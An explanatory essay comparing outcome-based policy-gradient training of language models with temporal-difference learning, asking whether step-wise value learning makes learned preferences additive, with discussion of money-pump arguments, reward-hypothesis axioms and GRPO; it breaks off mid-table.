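# Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning for Language Models, Temporal-Difference Learning and the Structure of Learned Preferences

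## The question and the two ways of learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system tries something, receives a score, called a reward, and changes so as to score better next time. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use it in the later stages of training. Usually, the model writes a complete response to a prompt, a grader gives the whole response a single number, and the training algorithm makes everything in a high-scoring response more likely. Temporal-difference learning, an older idea from the same field, keeps a running estimate of how well an attempt is going and corrects it at every step using the estimate one step later.

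The question is whether the choice between the two affects what the trained system comes to prefer. A system that learns a value for every step might come to value a course of action at the sum of the values of its steps. Training might not push a system that gets feedback only on whole answers to do this, which leaves open what its preferences would look like. The question also matters to philosophers. Some of their best-known arguments that a rational agent must maximise expected utility describe an agent who accepts a ruinous series of trades, and at least some of those arguments work only if the agent values the series at the sum of the separate trades.

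### A response as a series of choices

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one, appends it, and repeats until the model produces an end marker or the response hits a length limit. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, translate this into the standard vocabulary. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy, meaning the rule that turns a state into probabilities over actions, is the language model itself. Each new state is just the old one with a token added, so all the randomness comes from the policy. (A model that runs code or searches the web also receives text it did not write, and that text joins the state.)

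An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the end of the response or of the last interaction. The reward is the number assigned to that attempt. It may come from a model trained on human comparisons between answers, a program that checks a mathematical result or runs tests on code, or another language model acting as judge. An outcome reward is a single score for the complete response, while a process reward scores an intermediate step, such as one line of a derivation.

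The return from a given point is the total reward from there to the end of the episode:

G(t) = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later. Yang and colleagues report that in language-model training γ is commonly 1 and the intermediate rewards are typically all zero. The sum then reduces to its last term, so every token in the response has the same return, which is the final score.

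Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same set-up at a coarser level. The prompt is the state, the whole completion is the action, and each episode consists of one prompt and one completion. Setting γ to 1 helps the algorithm treat every token as part of that one action. Both descriptions are common, so a 500-token answer can count as 500 actions or as one.

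A value function gives the expected return from a state if the policy stays the same. Nobody knows the true function for a language model, so developers who want one train an estimate of it, called a critic. According to Lambert, the critic is usually an additional copy of the language model that outputs a number at each token. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a value of 0.7 halfway through a response is a forecast that the policy would finish correctly from there about seven times in ten.

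### The two update rules

A policy gradient method changes the policy directly. In its simplest form it runs an episode, waits for the return, and then adjusts the model's parameters θ for each token a that the model produced in state s:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

The term π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to that token, and its gradient points in the direction that makes the token more probable. The step size α is a small positive number. The update pushes up the probability of every token in a response that scores 1 and has no effect when the response scores 0.

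This is crude on any single episode, because a sensible step in a failed answer earns nothing and a blunder in a successful one is reinforced as much as the steps around it. Yang and colleagues describe the observed return as an unbiased estimate with high variance, meaning that it is right on average but can be far off in a small sample. To reduce the variance, developers replace G with G − b(s), where the baseline b(s) is an estimate of the return expected from state s. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average update as long as it depends only on the state. The probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to one, so an equal bonus for every token cancels out.

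One baseline takes little compute and needs no critic. The developer samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the average score of the others. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, uses a closely related comparison. Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The baseline is 1/3 for each success, giving a signal of +2/3, and 2/3 for each failure, giving a signal of −2/3. This signal estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out, or is likely to turn out, than expected beforehand. In symbols, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s and V is the expected return before choosing an action.

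Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates the value estimate. With γ at 1, the rule is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [ r + V(next state) − V(s) ]

The target is r + V(next state), the reward from the step plus the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. The quantity in square brackets is the TD error. If the critic values a half-written proof at 0.4 and then at 0.7 after the next line, the error is +0.3, and the rule raises the earlier estimate a little before the proof is finished. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, call this bootstrapping, because it updates estimates partly from other learned estimates "without waiting for a final outcome". The alternative is to wait until the episode ends and replace r + V(next state) with the return the episode actually produced, which is called the Monte Carlo return.

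| | Policy gradient with observed return | Temporal-difference learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the update changes | The probabilities of the tokens in the response | The value estimate of the state before the step |
| Learning signal | G − b(s) | r + V(next state) − V(s) |
| Earliest moment for an update | After the episode ends | After one step |
| Main source of error | Luck in the sampled episodes | Mistakes in the later value estimates |

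As the first row of the table shows, one rule adjusts behaviour and the other adjusts a forecast, so a developer can use both at once. A forecast affects behaviour only when something acts on it. The system can pick the action with the highest estimated value, or the critic can supply the advantage in a policy gradient, which is called actor-critic. A critic can also learn entirely from Monte Carlo returns, without bootstrapping. Contrasting "policy gradient" with "TD learning" therefore confuses what is being trained with the target it is trained on. The target matters more for the question about preferences.

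Targets also come in degrees. A setting called lambda, between 0 and 1, mixes the two kinds by adding up the TD errors from the present step onward and giving less weight to the later ones:

A(t) = δ(t) + λ·δ(t+1) + λ²·δ(t+2) + …

Each δ is a TD error, and γ is again 1. Suppose a three-token response ends with a score of 1, and the critic's estimates before the three tokens are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. The TD errors are then 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5. With lambda at 0, the first token's advantage is 0.3. This is pure bootstrapping, because the token gets credit only for the change it made in the critic's estimate. With lambda at 1, the advantage is the sum of the TD errors, 0.6. The intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the final score minus the first estimate, so the critic serves only as a baseline. With lambda at 0.5, the advantage is 0.325.

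### Schick's objection to the money pump

The link to preferences comes from an old argument about irrationality. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates it with a job applicant in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, since the pay is much better. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it has more prestige for slightly less money. But she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason, so her preferences form a cycle. A corrupt dean charges her $20 for each swap. After three swaps she has lost $60 and is back to her original contract, and the dean can start again.

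Such arguments are meant to rule out much more than circular preferences. Expected-utility coherence means having preferences that can be represented as maximising the probability-weighted average of a single utility function over outcomes. Gustafsson derives it, for gambles with finitely many outcomes, from four conditions: the agent can compare any two options, its preferences are transitive, mixing two options with the same third one does not change their ranking, and no outcome is so good or so bad that it decides the choice however small its probability. He supports the first three with money pumps and the fourth with something close to one. Writers on AI have used this reasoning to predict that sufficiently advanced systems will maximise expected utility. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* lays out and disputes that prediction.

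Frederic Schick objected in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps", published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1986. The applicant will pay $20 for any one of the swaps if that swap is the only one on the table. The dean's profit, however, depends on her paying for all three. To get from the first fact to the second, one has to suppose that three swaps together are worth to her what they are worth separately, added up. For two items Schick's condition is:

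v(A and B) = v(A) + v(B)

Her circular preferences don't commit her to that. Each swap on its own is worth at least $20 to her, but together they return her to the contract she started with, so the series is worth nothing to her and she can decline to pay $60 for it. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, makes the same point about bets offered one after another. Once she has taken a first bet, a second is worth whatever it adds to the pair, which may differ from what she would have paid for the second bet alone.

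Values can be sub-additive, meaning that a combination is worth less than the sum of its parts. Armendt illustrates this with someone who has $2, needs $1 for the bus, and would much prefer a $6 cab. He will stake $1 on a die showing six, for a prize of $6, or make the same bet on five, but not both, because losing both would mean walking home. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the opposite case, two bets whose prizes each fall short of a bus ticket but together cover it, so each bet is worth little alone but the pair is worth a good deal. Both examples violate what Hájek calls the package principle, that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of the values of the individual bets.

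An obvious repair is to state the prizes in units of value instead of dollars, so that they already account for the walk home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* entry points out that this still assumes, directly or indirectly, that the values are additive. Armendt offers a partial defence. He argues that someone who gives extra weight to compounded losses should already have objected to an earlier assumption of the betting model, that a person's odds stay the same when the stakes double. This defence covers only sub-additive values. He concedes that it doesn't cover super-additive ones, such as those of a person who would pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones covering the same risks, though he thinks such cases are less common.

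Gustafsson finds the three-swap version of the money pump unconvincing because an agent who knows all the offers in advance can see where they lead and stop, a point for which he cites Schick. But he does not think the agent may refuse the last swap merely because of what she paid for the first two. By then she can no longer keep the original contract for free, so refusing for that reason would mean basing her decision on a sunk cost.

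His main reply is a pump with only one payment. The dean first offers to let the applicant keep the full professorship and make no further offers if she pays him $20. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post in exchange for the full one, and if she refuses that too, the assistant post. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take the assistant post, so at the middle offer she is in effect choosing between associate and assistant, and would take associate. At the start, then, she is choosing between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, and she pays as long as she prefers the first. Schick's formula does not apply because there is no series of payments to add up. The applicant could still avoid paying by resolving at the outset to refuse every offer and sticking to it, but Gustafsson argues that this is not a rational policy. Schick's objection therefore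 counts against pumps that collect a fee at several points, and much less against this one.

### Splitting credit and adding up values

Philosophers use "additive" for value in general as well as for bets. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, takes it to mean that a whole is worth exactly what its parts are worth added together, which rules out what ethicists call organic unities, wholes worth more or less than that sum. Applied to a sequence of actions, preferences are additive, or separable, when each part contributes the same amount in any company. For a sequence of two parts:

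v(x, y) = f(x) + g(y)

We can test whether preferences are additive by swapping one part for another and seeing how much the value of the whole changes. If they are additive, the change doesn't depend on the remaining parts. The alternative is package valuing, where the agent values the sequence as a whole, as the applicant does when turning down the three swaps as a series. A part's contribution can then depend on its neighbours.

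Learning algorithms also split wholes into parts, in a different sense. Credit decomposition means dividing an episode's score among its steps in order to learn from it. In the three-token example, the tokens received 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5. These figures add up to the final score minus the critic's first estimate, and they would under any scoring rule, however much it depended on how the tokens fit together. This is because each figure depends on a state, and the state contains everything written so far. The word "therefore" can receive positive credit after one premise and negative credit after another. An episode's score can therefore be divided neatly among its steps even when the preferences badly fail the swap test.

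Views differ on whether the first kind of splitting tends to lead to the second in a trained system. One view is that learning values step by step favours additive preferences. Another treats the whole response as a single action, so there are no separate steps to assign values to. A third is that bootstrapped and observed returns estimate the same quantity, and that the choice between them affects the noise and errors of training more than its aim.

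### A two-word example

A very small task is enough to compare these views. The model answers with exactly two words, each either L or R. The grader scores the finished answer 1 if the words differ and 0 if they match.

| | Second word L | Second word R |
|---|---|---|
| **First word L** | 0 | 1 |
| **First word R** | 1 | 0 |

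## The view that learning step by step favours additive preferences

No way of scoring the two words separately can reproduce that table. The case for linking step-by-step learning with additive preferences starts from this fact. Standard reinforcement learning values a sequence of events by adding up a reward for each event, and only some preferences fit that form. Temporal-difference learning does the same at every update, since its target adds one step's reward to a value for the remaining steps. On this view, a system trained that way can learn little except additive preferences.

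Several theorems establish which preferences fit the additive form, but they do not show what a trained system will end up preferring.

### Why per-word rewards fail in the two-word task

Suppose the first word earns a reward f and the second a reward g, each depending only on the word itself. To match the grader, the rewards must satisfy four equations:

f(L) + g(R) = 1
f(R) + g(L) = 1
f(L) + g(L) = 0
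f(R) + g(R) = 0

The scores of the two mixed answers add up to 2, and those of the two matching answers add up to 0. But if each score is the sum of a reward for each word, both totals equal f(L) + f(R) + g(L) + g(R), so no choice of rewards works. The same is true of any scores that rank both mixed answers above both matching ones, because that sum would have to be greater than itself. Discounting the second word's reward doesn't help, since γ times g is still a function of the second word.

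Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* the general result that some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. The result holds for each of three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). One of their counterexamples, which is equivalent to the two-word task, has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state.

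Per-word rewards rule out a larger share of preferences as answers get longer. There are 14 ways to divide the four two-word answers into a good group and a bad group. Per-word rewards can place every good answer above every bad one in 12 of them, failing only when the good group is LR and RL or LL and RR. They can do so for 102 of the 254 divisions of three-word answers, and for 1,880 of the 65,534 divisions of four-word answers. (Mathematicians call the divisions that work threshold functions.) Abel and colleagues also consider a stricter test, in which all the good options must tie for first place. "Anything but RR" fails this test, because if LL, LR and RL have equal totals, RR must have the same total. It passes the looser test, because a small penalty for R in each position puts RR last.

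Additive rewards can always single out one best answer. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a designer with one desired policy in mind can pay +1 for each action that follows it and −1 for each action that doesn't. If the desired answer is LR, the totals are:

| Answer | Grader's score | Sum of per-word rewards |
|---|---|---|
| LR | 1 | 2 |
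| RL | 1 | −2 |
| LL | 0 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 0 |

A model that maximises the right-hand column writes LR and gets full marks from the grader. The grader also gives RL full marks, but the per-word rewards rank it last. This matters only when LR is unavailable. If somebody else has already written R as the first word, the per-word rewards are higher for a second R, and the resulting answer, RR, scores 0. Money pumps depend on comparisons of this kind, because the dean offers the job applicant one pair of contracts at a time and her favourite may not be among them.

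### The axioms behind a sum of rewards

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They begin with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that yield different histories with given probabilities. If these preferences satisfy the four expected-utility axioms, which Gustafsson defends with money pumps, then every complete history has a utility u. The axioms do not constrain how the parts of a history contribute to its utility.

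To obtain a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For every step t and all lotteries A and B over what comes next, the agent must be indifferent between two mixtures:

1/(1+γ(t)) · (t then A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · B
1/(1+γ(t)) · (t then B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · A

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. The axiom is easiest to understand when γ(t) is 1, which turns both mixtures into fair coin flips. One coin yields either "t then A" or B alone, and the other yields either "t then B" or A alone. With either coin, the agent has an even chance of going through t, of getting A and of getting B. Indifference between the coins means the agent doesn't care whether t comes before A or before B.

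In terms of utility, the axiom amounts to:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) is the utility of t alone, the equation becomes u(t then A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A), a reward for the step plus a discounted value for the rest. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference has this form exactly when it satisfies all five axioms, and they provide a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

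The two-word ranking violates the fifth axiom under any choice of discounts. The grader's scores make R the better continuation after L, so u(R) must exceed u(L), but they make L the better continuation after R, so u(L) must also exceed u(R). Bowling and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the two-state example from Abel's paper.

They also give a more familiar preference that the axiom forbids, a strong dislike of variance. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to take 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it takes the opposite of what it received, so its total is always 1. No Markov reward makes this policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that such rewards cannot express most risk-sensitive tasks or most tasks with several objectives.

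Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach the plain, undiscounted sum with an axiom they call additivity. Take two pasts, τ₁ and τ₂, that end in the same state, two lotteries L and M over what happens from there, any other lotteries N and K, and any probability p. Writing ≿ for "is at least as good as", the axiom requires that

p(τ₁ then L) + (1−p)N ≿ p(τ₁ then M) + (1−p)K

holds exactly when

p(τ₂ then L) + (1−p)N ≿ p(τ₂ then M) + (1−p)K.

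N and K act as counterweights that show how much better L is than M, as well as which is better. So the axiom means that exchanging one past for another leaves the gap between two futures unchanged. In practice, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh explain, one can optimise each part of a trajectory separately and ignore the parts already settled.

Dropping N and K gives a weaker axiom, memorylessness, under which the past may change how much better one future is than another, but not which is better. For example, suppose a guest values dinner at 1 with wine and 0 without, and the concert afterwards at 10 with a great pianist and 9 with a good one. Wine makes her drowsy, so any concert after it is worth a tenth as much to her. She prefers wine if the evening ends with dinner, and she prefers the great pianist whether or not she has been drinking. But wine followed by the great pianist is worth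 1 + 1 = 2, less than the 9 she gets from no wine followed by the good pianist. Memorylessness allows this ranking, but additivity rules it out because it requires two improvements to add up to an improvement.

| Added to the four axioms | Utility of step t followed by τ | Possible effect of t on later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any number for the whole sequence | Can reverse them |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)·u(τ), with m(t) above 0 | Can make them matter more or less |
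| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)·u(τ), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 | Can make them matter less, or not at all |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(τ) | None |

Bowling and colleagues show that additivity is equivalent to their axiom with every γ(t) set to 1. If γ(t) varies with the step, the contribution of a later part still depends on what came before, as with the pianist after the wine, so the preferences are not additive in the sense of the swap test. They become additive when the discount is the same for every step. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state a fixed-discount version of the axiom, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses another to work out which objectives step-by-step planning can handle. Since language-model training commonly sets γ to 1, additivity is the relevant condition there.

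Shakerinava and colleagues drop the continuity axiom so that some outcomes can take absolute priority over others, and rewards become lists of numbers ranked by priority. If memorylessness is assumed, the value of a sequence is still a reward for the first step plus a rescaled value for the rest, so the restriction does not come from reducing goals to one number.

### Combining objectives with different time preferences

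A person can violate the fifth axiom without disliking variance or caring about patterns. Having two ordinary goals can be enough. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the agent discounts future play by half for each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, since the benefits of work arrive late anyway. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

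| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the agent faces the same four plans with the same values each day, so it keeps playing and ends up with the worst of the four.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He assumes that each objective, and the combination, satisfies the expected-utility axioms, that plans don't reverse merely because time has passed, and that the combination is indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is. These assumptions imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values. The sum would have to discount each objective at its own rate, which fixed weights can't do if the rates differ. The remedy is to multiply each weight by its objective's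 discount factor at every step, so that the weights depend on history. After one day, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 and another day of play followed by work is worth 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. A designer can implement this by adding one number per objective to the state.

The result shows that sums of Markov rewards cannot express some reasonable goals, but it gives less support to a contrast between additive preferences and package valuing. In the work-and-play example, the only thing the agent needs to know about its history is which day it is. Playing on day three contributes the same amount whatever the agent did on days one and two, so its preferences over whole plans pass the swap test. They fail to be Markov only because the same action needs a different reward on different days. The conflict would not arise if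 every objective had the same discount factor, as when γ is 1 throughout. Pitis extends the result to policies that choose at random, as language models do, but justifies the extension on practical grounds rather than from the axioms.

### Value functions that leave out the history

The theorems so far concern what rewards can express and do not involve temporal-difference learning. Temporal-difference learning matters when the value function receives an incomplete description of the situation.

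Suppose a fair coin picks the first word in the two-word task, and the value function's input contains the word being considered and its position but not the previous word. The second word succeeds only if it differs from the first, so L and R each succeed half the time and both have a value of 0.5. A system acting on these values has no reason to prefer either word and scores 0.5 on average. It could score 1 every time if the input included the first word.

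If the first word is L 80% of the time, the value of R as a second word rises to 0.8 and that of L falls to 0.2. The value function then rates R above L even after an R, where R is the worse word. This is the strongest case for the view, because the grader's rule depends entirely on how the words fit together, but the learner has turned it into a separate value for each word because its input allows nothing else.

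The problem so far comes from the incomplete input, since averaging observed scores over it would also give 0.5 and 0.5 with the fair coin. Bootstrapping loses further information, which affects the values of the first word. Suppose the coin is still fair, but the model writes R as its second word 80% of the time, regardless of the first. Answers that begin with L then score 0.8 on average, and answers that begin with R score 0.2. A Monte Carlo learner finds this gap because it records the final score that followed each first word. A TD learner with lambda at 0 values each first word by its estimate for the next input. That input is "one word written" in both cases, so both first words get 0.5 and the learner has no evidence that L is the better start.

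Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) analyse this difference in general in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*. Their example is a T-shaped maze in which the colour of the first square shows which way to turn at the far end. The corridor looks the same in every episode, so an agent that uses only its current observation cannot tell which way to turn when it reaches the junction. In a model built from those observations, turning up succeeds half the time. They show that one-step TD computes correct values for this simplified model, whereas Monte Carlo learning averages the returns from the real maze.

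The two estimates always agree when the state contains everything relevant to the future, and almost always differ in a broad class of problems where it doesn't. Allen and colleagues use the gap between them as a sign that the state is missing relevant information. They trained agents with memory to reduce this gap, and those agents often did better than a baseline with a single value network and never did worse.

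Some current training of language-model agents also leaves out part of the history. An agent that takes dozens of actions builds up a very long record, so developers often split an episode into separate steps and give the model only its most recent interactions. According to *TAPO* (2026), recent work usually treats each step as an independent sample. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduces GiGPO, which takes several attempts at one task, groups the steps at which the environment was in the same state, and compares the outcomes of the actions taken there. In a simulated shop, for instance, it can compare actions taken on the same page and rank opening the first item above opening the second, and both above going to the next page, even though the attempts may have reached the shared page by different routes.

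He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, measured the effect by comparing advantage estimates, using steps that shared both the current state and the recent history as the standard. GiGPO's estimates were noticeably biased, and giving every step the whole episode's score produced considerably more bias. Steps with matching histories were too rare to train on alone, so they combined several groupings and gave more weight to those with more history in common. Small open models trained this way did better on simulated household tasks and online shopping than models trained with existing methods.

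This result is evidence against a simple version of the view. Both biased methods work from observed returns and use no critic, so bootstrapping cannot be the cause. Pooling steps with different pasts is enough to produce values that ignore the past, even when the only reward comes at the end of the episode. The better task scores after restoring some history show that omitting it hurt performance, but not that the omission made the models' preferences additive.

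### If the state contains the whole history

The most serious objection is that none of these restrictions applies when the state records everything that has happened. The additivity axiom compares two pasts that end in the same state. If the state is the full text so far, two partial answers in the same state are identical, so there are no distinct pasts to exchange.

The two-word task shows how little then remains of the restriction. Let the first word earn nothing, and let the second earn 1 if it differs from the first and 0 if it doesn't. The rewards now add up to the grader's score for all four answers. The earlier proof no longer applies, because g depends on both words. The same device works for any grader at all. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the change it makes in the utility of the history:

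r(t; h) = u(h then t) − u(h)

These rewards always add up to the utility of the complete history, so the reward hypothesis becomes trivially true with only the four standard axioms. They set this solution aside because it requires complete memory, which a limited agent may not have. Abel and colleagues exclude history-based rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows too fast for learning. Neither objection is decisive for a language model answering a single prompt, because its state already contains everything it has written. The solution doesn't always need the entire past either. In the two-word task, remembering one letter is enough. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state when a goal doesn't fit the Markov form.

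Economists treat habits in a similar way. Someone used to expensive restaurants enjoys a modest meal less than someone who rarely eats out, so the value of tomorrow's dinner depends on earlier dinners. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which such preferences still have a recursive form, with the value at each date built from the value at the next. This is possible because the history enters the calculation at every date. Values can therefore be learned recursively even when the parts interact strongly.

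Defenders of the view can argue instead that additive preferences are easier to learn. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 2.5 billion possible two-token answers, so no system learns a separate value for each. A neural network has to generalise from the texts it has seen, and it may learn values that hold across many contexts before it learns the exceptions. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture about neural networks and not a consequence of the axioms. It also applies to a policy trained directly on outcome rewards, which has to generalise in the same way. To support the original view, defenders would have to show that bootstrapping strengthens the tendency to learn general values first.

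### From the reward to the trained agent

Even when the state is incomplete and the reward is a sum over separate steps, the argument has a gap. The theorems relate a preference to a reward that represents it, but they don't describe how training on that reward affects a system's preferences.

Abel and colleagues concentrate on what reward can express and leave learning dynamics to future work. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) do say that writing down a Markov reward forces a goal to obey the five axioms, but they mean the goal the designer is trying to convey. Bowling and colleagues treat the designer's preferences and the agent's as separate cases. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that rewards inferred from an agent's behaviour may be inadequate unless the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, which leaves open whether they do.

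Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe reward as a language for expressing preferences. The numbers have no meaning of their own, and different reward functions can express the same preferences. Abel and Ho add that the link between reward and preferences depends on assumptions about how value relates to preference, and that other assumptions have yet to be explored.

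Other researchers assume additivity from the start. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) model how people choose between two unfinished sequences, such as two stretches of a chess game. A person in their model adds up the rewards so far and an estimate of the value of the position where the sequence stops, which is the same calculation as a bootstrapped target. They prove that this lets a learner separate what the person wants from what the person believes will happen next. But they adopt as an axiom that a reward function represents the person's preferences, so their result can't show that people, or trained systems, value sequences in this way.

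Inferring additive preferences from additive rewards therefore requires assuming that training a system on a sum of rewards leads it to rank options by that sum, including options it seldom meets. Success at the task is weak evidence for this. Suppose one model trains on the +1 and −1 rewards for LR, another trains on the grader's scores, and both end up writing LR every time, even though the two reward schemes differ completely on RL and RR. An experimenter would have to remove LR and make each model choose between RL and RR to find out which it prefers.

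## The view that a whole response is one action

The grader in the two-word task can score only finished answers, not individual words. Most reinforcement learning on language models works the same way, so many researchers see no point in treating the words as separate actions. They describe the model as making one choice per prompt, from all the texts it could write, and receiving one number for it. If they are right, training never requires a value for each step, and the pressure towards additive preferences does not arise.

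### Prompts as contexts and responses as arms

The standard name for this kind of problem is a contextual bandit, after "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. In a bandit problem, a player chooses which arm to pull and collects a payout, which ends the round. In a contextual bandit, the player also sees some information before choosing. In *REINFORCE*, Wolfe uses the name for the set-up Lambert describes, in which the complete response is a single action. The prompt is the context and the grader's score is the payout. There are far too many possible responses to list as arms, so the model has to build one token by token.

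The idea predates chatbots. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025), machine translation researchers had already treated a whole translated sentence as a single action, in systems that learned from user ratings. Two papers from 2026, *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* by Gong, Ye and colleagues and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* by Choi, Ahn and colleagues, also treat a whole response as one action during training.

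Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, give two reasons for treating a whole response as one action. First, only the complete response earns a real reward. Second, nothing outside the model intervenes between one token and the next, whereas in chess the opponent replies between a player's moves.

They also tested whether modelling the individual tokens helps. One algorithm treated the response as a single action and subtracted a running average of past rewards. The other treated each token as an action and subtracted a critic's estimate at that token. GPT-4 judged whether each model's outputs beat reference answers. The single-action method won 70.7% of comparisons on a summarising task, against 70.4% for the per-token method. On a dialogue task it won 37.9% against 36.4% with one base model, and 55.3% against 52.3% with another. Leaving out the token-level modelling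 therefore didn't lower the win rate. But the models had about 7 billion parameters and their dialogue responses averaged around 100 tokens or fewer, so we can't conclude from this test that the same holds for reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

### From REINFORCE to GRPO

The goal of training in a contextual bandit is to raise the average score:

J(θ) = average of r(x, y) over prompts x and responses y

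The gradient of this average is:

∇J(θ) = average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, estimates it from sampled responses by moving the parameters in the direction (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x), where b is the baseline. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

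The factor (r − b) multiplies every term in this sum, so each token receives the same signal. Treating the tokens as separate actions with that shared signal would give the same update.

The running average is a poor baseline when prompts differ in difficulty, because a failure on a nearly impossible problem counts as much as a failure on an easy one. Comparing k responses to the same prompt with one another avoids this, and the method is called leave-one-out:

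A(i) = r(i) − (sum of the other scores) / (k − 1)

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response's own score, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A(i) = [r(i) − mean(r)] / std(r)

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right once.

| Method | Signal for the correct response | Signal for each wrong response |
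|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| Group average, no division | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 |

Gong and colleagues point out that counting a response's own score in the average shrinks the expected update by a factor of (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. Here the factor is 7/8, which affects the size of the step but not its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective because it changes how much weight different prompts get. If all eight responses score the same, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

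GRPO also limits how far one batch of responses can move the model. For each token, it computes the ratio ρ of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the response. The quantity to maximise is:

(1 / length of y) · sum over tokens of min[ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A]

The clip function limits the ratio used in the objective to a narrow band, so moving a token's probability further in the favoured direction doesn't improve the objective once the actual ratio has left the band. A separate penalty discourages drift from a reference model. At the first update on a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the same as REINFORCE's except that A replaces r − b and there is a division by length.

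*DeepSeekMath* gives every token in a response the same advantage, A(i), so in the example above a blunder in the one correct response gets +2.65 and sound reasoning in a wrong response gets −0.38. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) argues that sharing one advantage across all tokens can make the gradient noisier. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that departs from the bandit picture. A second model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If a response has three steps with normalised scores of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.7, the tokens in those steps get advantages of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively.

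### How two words learn from one score

The model can learn how two words fit together even when both get the same signal, as the two-word task shows. Suppose the model starts by choosing each word with a fair coin flip, so its average score is 0.5, which serves as the baseline. It writes LR, which scores 1, and LL, which scores 0.

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two words, which is 0 when they are equally likely. With a step size of 1, the updates are:

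| Sampled answer | Score minus baseline | Change in log-odds of starting with L | Change in log-odds of R after L |
|---|---|---|---|
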